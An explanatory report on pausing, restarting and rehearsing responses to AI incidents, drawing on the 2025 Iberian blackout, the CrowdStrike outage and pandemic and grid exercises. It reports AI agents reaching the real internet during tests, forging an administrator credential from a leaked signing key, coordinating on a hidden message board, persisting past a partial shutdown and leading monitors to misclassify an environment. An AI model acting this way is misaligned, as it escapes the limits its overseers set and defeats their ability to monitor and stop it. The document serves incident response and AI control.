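A limited step leaves both adversaries with less to gain. When the time limit expires, the team could keep holding the agents' riskiest actions, leave essential services running under close watch, and try a second channel. An urgent order that arrives just as the usual lines fail should raise suspicion, although a real attack could also cause both. If the sensors show that harm is growing quickly, the team should carry out the full shutdown without waiting for the call.

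Staff who carefully check a shutdown order may be relieved when it is cancelled and check the cancellation less carefully. An impostor who could not block the order could then reverse it by sending a false all-clear. A cancellation should therefore require the same call-back and the same number of people as the original order.

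## Restarting safely

A genuine all-clear can also do damage if responders give it too early. They can usually reverse a mistaken shutdown, but a restart exposes people again to whatever caused the emergency, and the restart itself can fail. Grid operators face both dangers when they have to restart a power system from nothing. On 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds and were not fully restored until the next morning.

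### How the Iberian grid collapsed

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators that succeeded UCTE, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the blackout as Europe's first from excessive voltage and names no single cause.

In the half hour before the collapse, power had twice begun to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators calmed the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. These steps reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage.

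Operators control voltage through reactive power, which is energy flowing back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing any work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Many Spanish solar and wind plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, so when their output fell after 12:32, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. Devices called shunt reactors could have absorbed more, but staff had to connect them by hand and had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the voltage was low.

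At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected automatically because of the high voltage, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later plants near Badajoz disconnected (727 megawatts), followed almost at once by others in several provinces (928 megawatts). Each loss left the grid with less capacity to absorb reactive power, so the voltage rose and caused further disconnections. By 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal were losing synchronisation with the rest of the European grid, and five seconds later the last link to France failed.

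Automatic load shedding worked as designed but could not help, because it is meant to correct a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity to run the pumps and controls that start them. A restart begins either with power from a neighbouring grid or with a black start, in which a specially equipped plant starts without outside power. ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) shows that Spain first used its connections to France and Morocco, then added black starts. Portugal's grid connects only to Spain's, so it had to begin with black starts at two plants, a hydroelectric station at Castelo de Bode and a gas-fired one at Tapada do Outeiro.

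Each plant that starts becomes the centre of an island, a small area with its own supply. Operators then connect customers a few at a time. In Portugal they began with steps of about 5 megawatts, then 10 and 30, according to INESC TEC's *The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout*, which warns that going too fast can cause another collapse. The reason is that new load slows the generators until the plant can respond. At first the frequency falls by approximately:

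(added load × 50) / (2 × H × plant capacity) hertz per second

Here H is the number of seconds for which the energy in the spinning machinery could supply the plant's full output. Suppose H is 4 and the island has 100 megawatts of capacity. Adding 5 megawatts of load makes the frequency fall by about 0.3 hertz per second. Adding 30 makes it fall by 1.9 hertz per second, so it would take about half a second to drop from 50 hertz to 49, where European grids start shedding load. Once the island has grown to 600 megawatts, adding 30 megawatts lowers the frequency only as fast as adding 5 did at first.

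Before joining two islands, operators match their voltages and frequencies and wait until their currents are in step. If one island runs at 50 hertz and the other at 50.1, they come into step once every ten seconds. Connecting them at the wrong moment can damage generators and black out both islands.

The table gives the main times in Spanish time. The times for the Moroccan and French lines and the Portuguese plants come from Sizzltek's *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, a copy of the Wikipedia article.

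| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | Both grids collapse |
| 13:04 | Power arrives from Morocco |
| 13:35 | Power arrives over the eastern lines from France |
| 15:30 | Eight black-start islands are running in Spain |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two plants start, after failed attempts |
| 18:36 | A line joins Portugal to Spain again |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is fully restored |
| 04:00 | All substations on Spain's transmission grid have power |
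| 07:00 | 99.95 per cent of Spanish demand is restored |
| 11:15 | Spain's operator announces normal operation |

The count of islands is from Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), the 07:00 figure is from Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, and the last entry is from Enlit World. Normal operation resumed more than seven hours after the last substation regained power.

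Restart attempts failed in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, the Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Power Magazine attributes the delays partly to plants that were difficult to start and to failed voice links at power stations and local distribution companies. Solar panels that the operators could not monitor or control also made isolated sections of the grid unstable.

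A faster restart may not even save time. Suppose a careful restart takes 12 hours. A faster one takes 8 if it succeeds, but each attempt has a 40 per cent chance of collapsing after 6 hours, and the operators must then begin again. Failed attempts add an average of 4 hours (6 × 0.4 / 0.6), so the faster method also takes 12 hours on average, and sometimes much longer.

### Harm that outlasts its cause

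On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its software for Windows computers. The update was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. It crashed an estimated 8.5 million devices before CrowdStrike withdrew it.

Cybersecurity Dive reported that many of these machines crashed again each time they restarted, often before they could download the correction. Someone had to start each one in a special mode and delete the faulty file. If that takes 15 minutes per machine, a company with 10,000 affected machines and 50 technicians needs 50 hours of round-the-clock work. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reported that about 99 per cent of the usual number of Windows machines were online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

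Similar damage can remain after a company stops an AI model. Agents may have changed records, created accounts or installed programs that keep running without them. If the company switches the model back on before finding these changes, the agents may start from a better position than they had the first time.

### What to know before a model runs again

OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July 2026 before it understood the agents' behaviour. But a developer may not be able to find the whole cause of an incident. ENTSO-E's panel took almost 11 months to publish its explanation of the blackout. Spain could not wait that long for power, so Red Eléctrica ran the restored grid with a wider safety margin, keeping more conventional power stations running to control the voltage.

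Anthropic faced this problem after its models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic says in its assessment that it found no single root cause for why one model, Claude Mythos 5, explained away signs that it was on the real internet. But it knew how the model had reached the internet, so it could close that route and watch for similar attempts. A reasonable minimum for restarting is therefore to know how the harm happened, block that path, and have a second safeguard in case the explanation is incomplete.

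Responders also need to know which copies and credentials remain. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found work left by earlier agents in a part of the software service that anyone on the network could read. It included an encrypted signing key, which the service used to create credentials, and the means to decrypt it. OpenAI reports that the agents used the key to make themselves a new administrator credential. Responders had to replace the key as well as cancel every existing credential, because agents with the key could make more.

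A search for remaining damage can also miss some of it. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. It had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access that contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

The fault may also exist in related models. Four Claude models took part in Anthropic's incidents, so switching to an older version would not necessarily have been safe. In a simulation of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they could behave better in a real system.

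### How OpenAI resumed its work

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company restarted work in stages after the Hugging Face intrusion. It first paused the use of its most advanced models in its research clusters for any work that could run code or reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then examined each kind of work separately.

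OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It did so partly because of the intrusion and partly because it had preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety, and that work on customer products continued.

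OpenAI made several conditions for resuming:

- Code written by a model, or otherwise untrusted, must run in a more strongly isolated environment.
- One compromised task or service must not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network.
- Automated monitors must cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, they must cover every use with tools.
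- Staff who cannot rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes should pause the work again.

The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI moved safety research to the new environments first. When it described the policy on 18 August, a significant number of Astra tasks were still paused and its largest planned training run was on hold until smaller runs provided more evidence about the model's behaviour.

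These conditions are much stricter than those of 7 July, but most concern the model's surroundings. The condition about the model itself, "stronger evidence of aligned behavior", has no published threshold, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI met it.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and also paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Anthropic had resumed most of this work by 31 August. Some environments stayed closed until someone could review them by hand or a better monitor was ready. Outside testers had to agree to check before each test that the environment was sealed, and to confirm that the task could be solved, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for a way round it.

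### Pressure to resume early

Both companies had reasons to hurry. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that each was reportedly preparing to go public at a trillion-dollar valuation, and that customers might leave for a rival's better model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify.

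A developer that pays only part of the cost of a second incident will tend to restart too soon. Waiting another day is worthwhile if:

fall in the chance of a second incident × harm from that incident > cost of the day's pause

Suppose a pause costs a company €2 million a day and a second incident would do €100 million of harm. The chance of a second incident is 30 per cent if the model restarts now, and the investigation halves that chance every two days. The first day of waiting cuts it by almost 9 percentage points, which reduces the expected harm by about €9 million. After five days the chance is about 5 per cent, and the company should restart because another day would reduce the expected harm by only €1.6 million, less than the pause costs. But if the company expects to bear only €20 million of the harm, even the first day saves it less than €2 million, and it would restart immediately.

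The person who approves a restart should therefore not be the one whose product is losing money. OpenAI says an internal safety group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, and a committee of its foundation's board provides oversight. The leaders still face the commercial pressure. An outside review could help, but it must begin before the restart. Anthropic had resumed most of its paused work while it was still planning an independent review by METR.

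Fixed exit criteria also make pressure to restart easier to resist. In April 2026, before it discovered these incidents, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. Staff flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems and put those back only after repairs. But a criterion is of little use if a busy reviewer can approve a case that doesn't meet it, and Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed the automated monitors' warnings.

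### Keeping the evidence

The fastest way to clean a computer is often to wipe and reinstall it, as Maersk did after NotPetya, but wiping destroys the record of what happened, which investigators may need. The panel investigating the Iberian blackout lacked fault records for some generators, so it could not explain why they had disconnected before the blackout, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*.

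OpenAI saved a copy of its compromised software service's storage on 5 July before rebuilding the service. The rebuild removed the agents' message board from the working system, but investigators later dated the first file agents wrote there to 20 April, probably using the saved copy. Responders should copy logs, memory and agents' messages before cleaning a machine, unless the delay would let serious harm continue.

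The copies may contain working passwords or keys, so they belong in storage that no agent can reach. OpenAI moved the research model's weights to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations, so that the model could still be studied but wasn't left where someone might run it by mistake.

### Partial service

Some users cannot wait for a full restart. REN's *Power outage across the Iberian Peninsula affects Portugal* (2025), the Portuguese grid operator's update on the day of the outage, listed hospitals, security forces, airports, and road and rail transport as top priorities for electricity.

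An AI company can rank its users in the same way, but it can also restore some functions before others. A hospital's model could resume summarising notes for doctors while still being blocked from sending orders or changing records. This gives patients most of the benefit with much less risk. The hospital still needs staff to check the summaries, because a fault in the model could affect them too.

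Users may also return faster than the service can handle. Suppose customers send 1,000 tasks an hour, the model is off for six hours, and it can handle 1,200 an hour when it returns. Because new tasks keep arriving, the model can clear only 200 of the 6,000 waiting tasks each hour, which would take 30 hours. During that time it would run at full capacity, and its monitors would have more to check than usual. Many of the old tasks may also be out of date, such as an order to pay a bill that someone has since paid by hand. The company should discard or recheck waiting tasks and stop customers' agents from restarting by themselves, much as grid operators need to control when solar panels reconnect.

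### A staged restart

A few successful test runs are weak evidence that a rare fault has been fixed. If a fault occurs in a share r of runs, the chance of not seeing it in n runs is (1 − r)^n. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs has a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in 100 runs, even if nobody has fixed anything. It takes about 3,000 clean runs to bring that chance down to 5 per cent. In general, reaching 5 per cent takes about 3/r clean runs.

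The table applies this to a company whose agents normally carry out 100,000 runs a day. The numbers are invented.

| Stage | What the agents may do | Share of normal traffic | Clean runs needed | Time | Fault rate the stage would probably reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed test | Repeat the tasks that led to the incident, without internet access or real passwords | None | 3,000 | 1 day | 1 in 1,000 |
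| Essential users | Read and draft | 10% | 30,000 | 3 days | 1 in 10,000 |
| Wider service | Take actions, which a gateway holds until someone approves them | 50% | 300,000 | 6 days | 1 in 100,000 |
| Full service | Take routine actions freely, within automatic limits | 100% | — | — | — |

Each stage can reveal only the faults that its conditions allow, so a stage in which agents may only read and draft will not show whether they would misuse a payment system. The sealed test must also include the hardest tasks. OpenAI reported that in the Hugging Face intrusion, 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. A test of the other 700 tasks might have revealed no problems.

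The calculation also assumes that the monitors detect every fault. If they catch only half, the company needs twice as many clean runs. A capable model may fool some monitors. Anthropic's new after-the-fact monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident when tested on it, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour. A run should count as clean only if independent network records agree with the monitor.

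Before the first stage begins, the company should write the rule for stopping again. An alarm that staff cannot dismiss within 30 minutes pauses the current stage. One confirmed breach, such as an agent creating an account or using a password nobody gave it, stops all stages and sends the model back to the sealed test. Any engineer on duty may order a stop, but two people must approve moving to the next stage, at least one of them from outside the product team.

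A model can pass every stage and still be unsafe. At full traffic, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 runs would appear about once a day, so irreversible actions should still need approval. If the original fault returns, the company should assume that its explanation of the cause was wrong or incomplete, and investigate again before it starts counting clean runs.

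## Practising the response before it is needed

A stopping rule, a telephone list or a shutdown order can fail the first time anyone uses it. Exercises are meant to expose such failures while they can do little harm. Before COVID-19, both Britain and the United States held large pandemic exercises that revealed serious weaknesses, many of which remained in 2020.

### Two rehearsals for a pandemic

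From 18 to 20 October 2016, Exercise Cygnus simulated a severe flu pandemic in the United Kingdom. More than 950 people took part, from 13 government departments, the devolved governments, the health service, eight local emergency-planning groups and six prisons, according to Public Health England's *Annex B* (2017).

The exercise report, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) released as evidence, found that the country's command structures were sound but its plans, policies and capability were not sufficient. Demand for services outstripped local capacity, and agencies lacked joint plans to meet it. According to BreakingNews.ie (2020), which wrote about the report after a newspaper obtained a leaked copy, it also raised doubts about whether social care could provide the support expected of it. In spring 2020, infections in care homes kept rising even after the lockdown began.

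The government did act on some of the findings. Documents from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry show that one of them, that the health service might struggle to expand its services in a pandemic, led to a second exercise in September 2018. This exercise, Pica, covered family doctors and other primary care. But an exercise can only reveal a shortage of staff or beds, and someone still has to pay for more.

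The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran through most of 2019. The City of Chicago (2019) listed two discussion exercises and a seminar between January and May, then four days in August when federal, state and private organisations acted out their roles. In the scenario, tourists spread a flu from China, and officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill. HuffPost, citing The New York Times, reported that a draft assessment found the country unprepared and that the government did little about many of the lessons. According to Government Technology, dozens of Connecticut health department staff took part, and many of them were leading the state's response to COVID-19 less than a year later.

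Britain had more than three years to act on its findings, while the United States had a few months. HHS's final report, *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report*, is dated January 2020, when the real outbreak had already begun. Its subjects include legal authority, funding and planning, and no government could have fixed all of these in a few months.

Both exercises also started late in the crisis. Participants in Cygnus had to cope with the peak of a pandemic, and Crimson Contagion began 47 days after the first outbreak, when the flu was already a pandemic. Neither gave officials much practice at responding in the first weeks of a pandemic, when the evidence is poor and action saves the most lives.

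### GridEx

North America's electricity industry holds an exercise called GridEx every two years. According to the American Public Power Association (2025), more than 370 organisations took part on 18 and 19 November 2025, 48 per cent more than in 2023, and a separate tabletop exercise followed on 20 November. The scenario was a coordinated attack by a hostile state, in which drones targeted equipment at several sites, including a nuclear power station.

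The exercise showed power companies that they lacked the legal authority to deal with drones in flight. US aviation law treats a drone like any other aircraft, so companies can detect one but may deal with it only once it is on the ground, Utility Dive reports. NERC, which organises the exercise, recommended that the US and Canadian governments identify technology that companies may legally use.

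The previous GridEx, in 2023, combined attacks on substations with false reports on social media and cyberattacks that disrupted the players' communications, according to ASIS International (2024). That exercise was closer to an AI incident than either pandemic exercise, because the players had to respond with damaged tools and unreliable information.

### Talking about a shutdown and carrying one out

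In a tabletop exercise, people sit together and explain what they would do. It is cheap and safe, and it quickly shows whether two people both think they are in charge, but it doesn't test whether a switch works or how long a step takes. A manager can say "I would ask the cloud provider to close the account" in five seconds, while the real call might take 40 minutes and end with the provider asking for a form.

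A live test switches something off. It can reveal expired passwords, missing permissions and forgotten copies, but it can also interrupt real work. Grid standards require companies to test their plans for cyber incidents at least every 15 months, which they can do on paper, and their recovery plans in an operational exercise at least every 36 months. MRO, a regional reliability organisation, describes a reduced version of GridEx for small power companies, with two short scenarios. A hospital that deploys AI agents could use a similar exercise.

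It is hard to prove that practice improves the response to a real emergency, because organisations that practise often may also have better staff and equipment, and years may pass before they face one. The evidence is clearer for individual skills, which instructors can measure repeatedly. People who learn resuscitation, for instance, lose much of the skill within months unless they practise again.

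The evidence for whole organisations is mostly single cases. For example, England's response to WannaCry was confused, and nobody had tested the plan locally. One case can't show whether practice would have prevented the confusion.

AI developers could produce better evidence, because they can repeat a test many times. For example, OpenAI could disguise the details of its 27 June 2026 alert and send it to on-call staff without warning, among harmless alerts. By repeating this over a year, the company would learn how often staff pause the activity within its 30-minute limit, and whether training makes them do so more often.

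### Planning for a threat nobody can predict

An organisation also has to choose what to practise. Pandemic flu was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not allow for people without symptoms spreading the disease. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that governments should work out which abilities they would need across many scenarios, instead of preparing for whichever AI threat seems most likely.

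The paper covers four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, and AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks. For each class, the team chose three features, each with two possible values. For cyberattacks, the features are whether someone intends the harm, whether few or many people have the technology, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The team then looked for scenarios to cover the eight possible combinations. This makes it harder for one fear to dominate the list, as terrorism did when it featured in 12 of 15 scenarios that US emergency planners once used.

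The team then listed 65 capabilities, each an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each scenario, raters judge whether the capability is needed, whether a competent government could improvise it in time and whether anything could replace it. They also score its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. A decision rule turns these answers into priorities. The "no-regret" rule accepts a needed capability that scores at least 2 for effectiveness and at most 2 for side effects. The "decisive-only" rule requires a 3 for effectiveness. The table uses invented scores to show how both rules apply to an agent that has copied itself to rented computers.

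| Capability | Effectiveness | Side effects | No-regret | Decisive-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put one agency in charge | 2 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Make cloud providers stop the agent's machines | 3 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Cut off a whole region's electricity | 3 | 3 | No | No |

In the paper's pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked first under nearly every rule. Most crises need both, whatever their cause, and neither does much damage if the alarm is false. The exception was the decisive-only rule. Mobilising institutions met it in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a deployed model met it in 32 per cent, more than any other capability.

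One of the paper's scoring conventions also favours coordination. When raters score a capability, they assume that the capabilities that take over from it already exist, so they score a government's ability to mobilise as if someone could carry out its decisions. Without a working shutdown measure, a well-organised government would only discover sooner that it couldn't stop the system.

The pilot suggests that loss of control needs the most preparation. In some of those scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities rated so far had no substitute. If each of the 12 had a 90 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, there would be only a 28 per cent chance (0.9¹²) that all of them worked, which is a reason to test them together. But the team itself assigned the scores, nobody has yet rated the other 52 capabilities, and Mengesha and colleagues call the ranking tentative. Their least demanding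 recommendations are naming a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking which contacts with AI companies and allies already exist, and these don't depend much on the ranking.

### RAND, CNAS and Gruetzemacher

Calls for AI emergency drills are at least two years old. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended that the US government hold drills regularly and use the results to update its plans. The research organisation RAND followed in July 2025 with *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues). The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* that November. The table compares the RAND and CNAS reports with the framework Gruetzemacher published in May 2026.

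| | RAND | CNAS | Gruetzemacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Loss of control | AI threats to US national security, including misuse | Loss of control that is extremely costly or impossible to reverse |
| Detection | A shared definition, better tests, tracking of computing power | More information from developers and a stronger government testing centre | Left out |
| Escalation | Developers write protocols, and governments consider mandatory reporting | The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads across agencies | Higher officials must approve harsher measures |
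| Containment | Fast, flexible measures that still need research | Updated government playbooks | Automatic breakers for accidents, step-by-step escalation against a hostile system |

All three treat prevention as not enough and call for international coordination. RAND and CNAS both recommend regular exercises, but RAND asks developers to test their own escalation protocols, while CNAS wants government, companies and nonprofits to practise together. A developer's internal exercise is easier to hold often and in secret, but only a joint exercise would have revealed in advance that OpenAI and Hugging Face had no quick way to find out they were investigating the same agents.

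CNAS and Gruetzemacher differ more on compulsion. CNAS worries about burdensome regulation and would prepare mandatory information-sharing and testing only in case voluntary measures fail. Gruetzemacher plans for three classes of far more drastic measures. Class 0 affects at most a single data centre, class 1 restricts networks and computing more widely, and class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as electricity, which could deprive billions of people of food, water and medicine. Gruetzemacher argues that officials will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know that society can survive it. Exercises can provide some of that knowledge, for example by having a hospital work for a day without its AI systems.

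Gruetzemacher's framework leaves out detection and verification, so an exercise based on it alone would begin after the alarm had been confirmed. It would start too late, as the pandemic exercises did, and skip the steps that took the most time in 2026.

### AI exercises so far

Little is public about exercises for AI incidents in 2025 and 2026. In October 2026, Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately planning for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios, but did not say who took part or what the results were. Anthropic declined to comment. The planning Curi describes is mainly political,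 especially how to educate members of Congress before they write new laws. It may help the companies after a disaster, but it does not give them practice in finding or stopping an AI agent.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA held two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents with companies in 2024 and used them to write a playbook for sharing information. China issued guidelines in September 2025 that sort incidents involving generative AI services into ten categories and four levels of severity. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guidelines also call on providers to prepare for incidents and to assess their own response afterwards.

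### One exercise in full

The following exercise takes a morning and involves a developer, its cloud provider, a hospital group and a government duty office. Twelve copies of a harmless test agent run in a separate cloud account and log in to dummy hospital accounts. The players have to actually stop the agents. Only the organisers know the script, and the players know only which fortnight the exercise will happen in.

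Preparation for the AI exercise can follow the example of GridEx, a power-grid exercise. PJM (2025), a regional grid coordinator, scheduled a telephone test about two weeks before GridEx and a notification test about a week before. The organisers of the AI exercise should leave one wrong number in the phone list so that players practise working around it. Every message should start with the word "exercise", a code phrase should announce any real emergency, and two organisers should be able to close the test account immediately.

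| Time | What happens | What the players need to do | Times to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The twelve copies start | Nothing yet | Start of the harm |
| 09:10 | A monitor flags odd logins among 30 routine alerts | Notice the alert and page someone who can stop the agent | When that person answers |
| 09:20 | A fake ransom note names a criminal gang | Check whether the developer's own agents could have reached the accounts | When someone identifies the agent |
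| After identification | The official who may order a shutdown is on a flight, and the deputy's number is wrong | Find the next authorised person | First call, and the order |
| After identification | The hospital knows only what others tell it | Warn the hospital, which cancels the exposed passwords | When the warning is sent, read and acted on |
| After the order | Cancelling a credential stops nine copies, but three use another one in a second data centre, and the dashboard shows all twelve as stopped | Check the cloud provider's traffic record and stop the rest | When nine stop, when someone notices the other three, and when the last one stops |

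The organisers add simulated harm. Two accounts are affected at 09:00, and the number doubles every 30 minutes as long as any copy is running. The hospital can repair 64 accounts, so the last copy must stop within 150 minutes (30 × log₂(64/2)), by 11:30.

Suppose the right person answers the page at 09:25, someone identifies the agent at 10:15, and the shutdown order comes at 10:50. Nine copies stop at 10:58 and the other three at 11:50, so the players miss the limit by 20 minutes and about 102 accounts are affected. If the first shutdown had stopped all twelve copies, about 31 accounts would have been affected. The incomplete shutdown added 52 minutes, compared with 50 for the false lead and 35 for the search for an authorised person. The developer should therefore start by making a complete list of the agent's credentials.

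A second run with the same script would mostly test the players' memory, so the organisers should keep the same measurements but change the false lead, the missing person and the reason some copies survive. One run in four could be a false alarm, so that players don't learn to shut everything down at once.

### Making the results count

Organisers who judge their own exercise can choose goals that are easy to meet. NERC found that its 2019 GridEx exercise, with 7,000 participants, had met six of its seven objectives, according to Daily Energy Insider. But an organisation can largely achieve some of these objectives, such as exercising response plans, engaging senior leaders and gathering lessons, just by holding the exercise. PJM asked participants to write one to three of the events they would face. Participants know their own systems best, but they can leave out the failure they most fear.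 An outsider should write at least one event, and the organisers should set the time limits before the exercise starts.

Cygnus and Crimson Contagion produced harsh findings about the governments that ran them, but the public saw those findings late. Health Secretary Matt Hancock announced the publication of the Cygnus report in a written statement to Parliament on 20 October 2020, four years after the exercise ended and months after the report leaked (Hancock 2020). Secrecy probably made participants more candid, and a full report on an AI exercise could show an attacker which shutdown measures fail. A company could still publish the times recorded in an exercise and the number of unrepaired faults without describing the faults.

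Critics object that exercises rehearse the last crisis, which is partly true of Cygnus, since it tested a flu plan. AI companies would make the same mistake if they only replayed the Hugging Face intrusion, and might be unprepared for a slow theft of data or a problem with a model that many people run on their own computers. Choosing scenario features at random from a list like the one in Mengesha and colleagues' paper would make the exercises more varied. Exercises can also cover tasks that are useful in almost any scenario, such as finding a deputy or checking that a machine has really stopped.

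The lack of any duty to act on the findings is harder to overcome. Manny Cancel, head of the centre that runs GridEx, told reporters after the 2023 exercise that its lessons were useless unless people applied them, according to Daily Energy Insider. Senior participants met again the following March to agree on the recommendations, and some companies had already started carrying them out. But the main 2025 recommendation on drones was addressed to two governments, which had no obligation to follow it.

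Each finding therefore needs a named owner, a budget and a deadline, and the owner should have to repeat the failed step in a live test. If the developer in the example fixes its credential list, it can start twelve new copies a month later and time the shutdown again. A regulator or outside auditor could require proof of that second test. When a finding needs a new law, the owner can at least send it to the responsible minister or legislative committee and publish the date it was sent and any reply.
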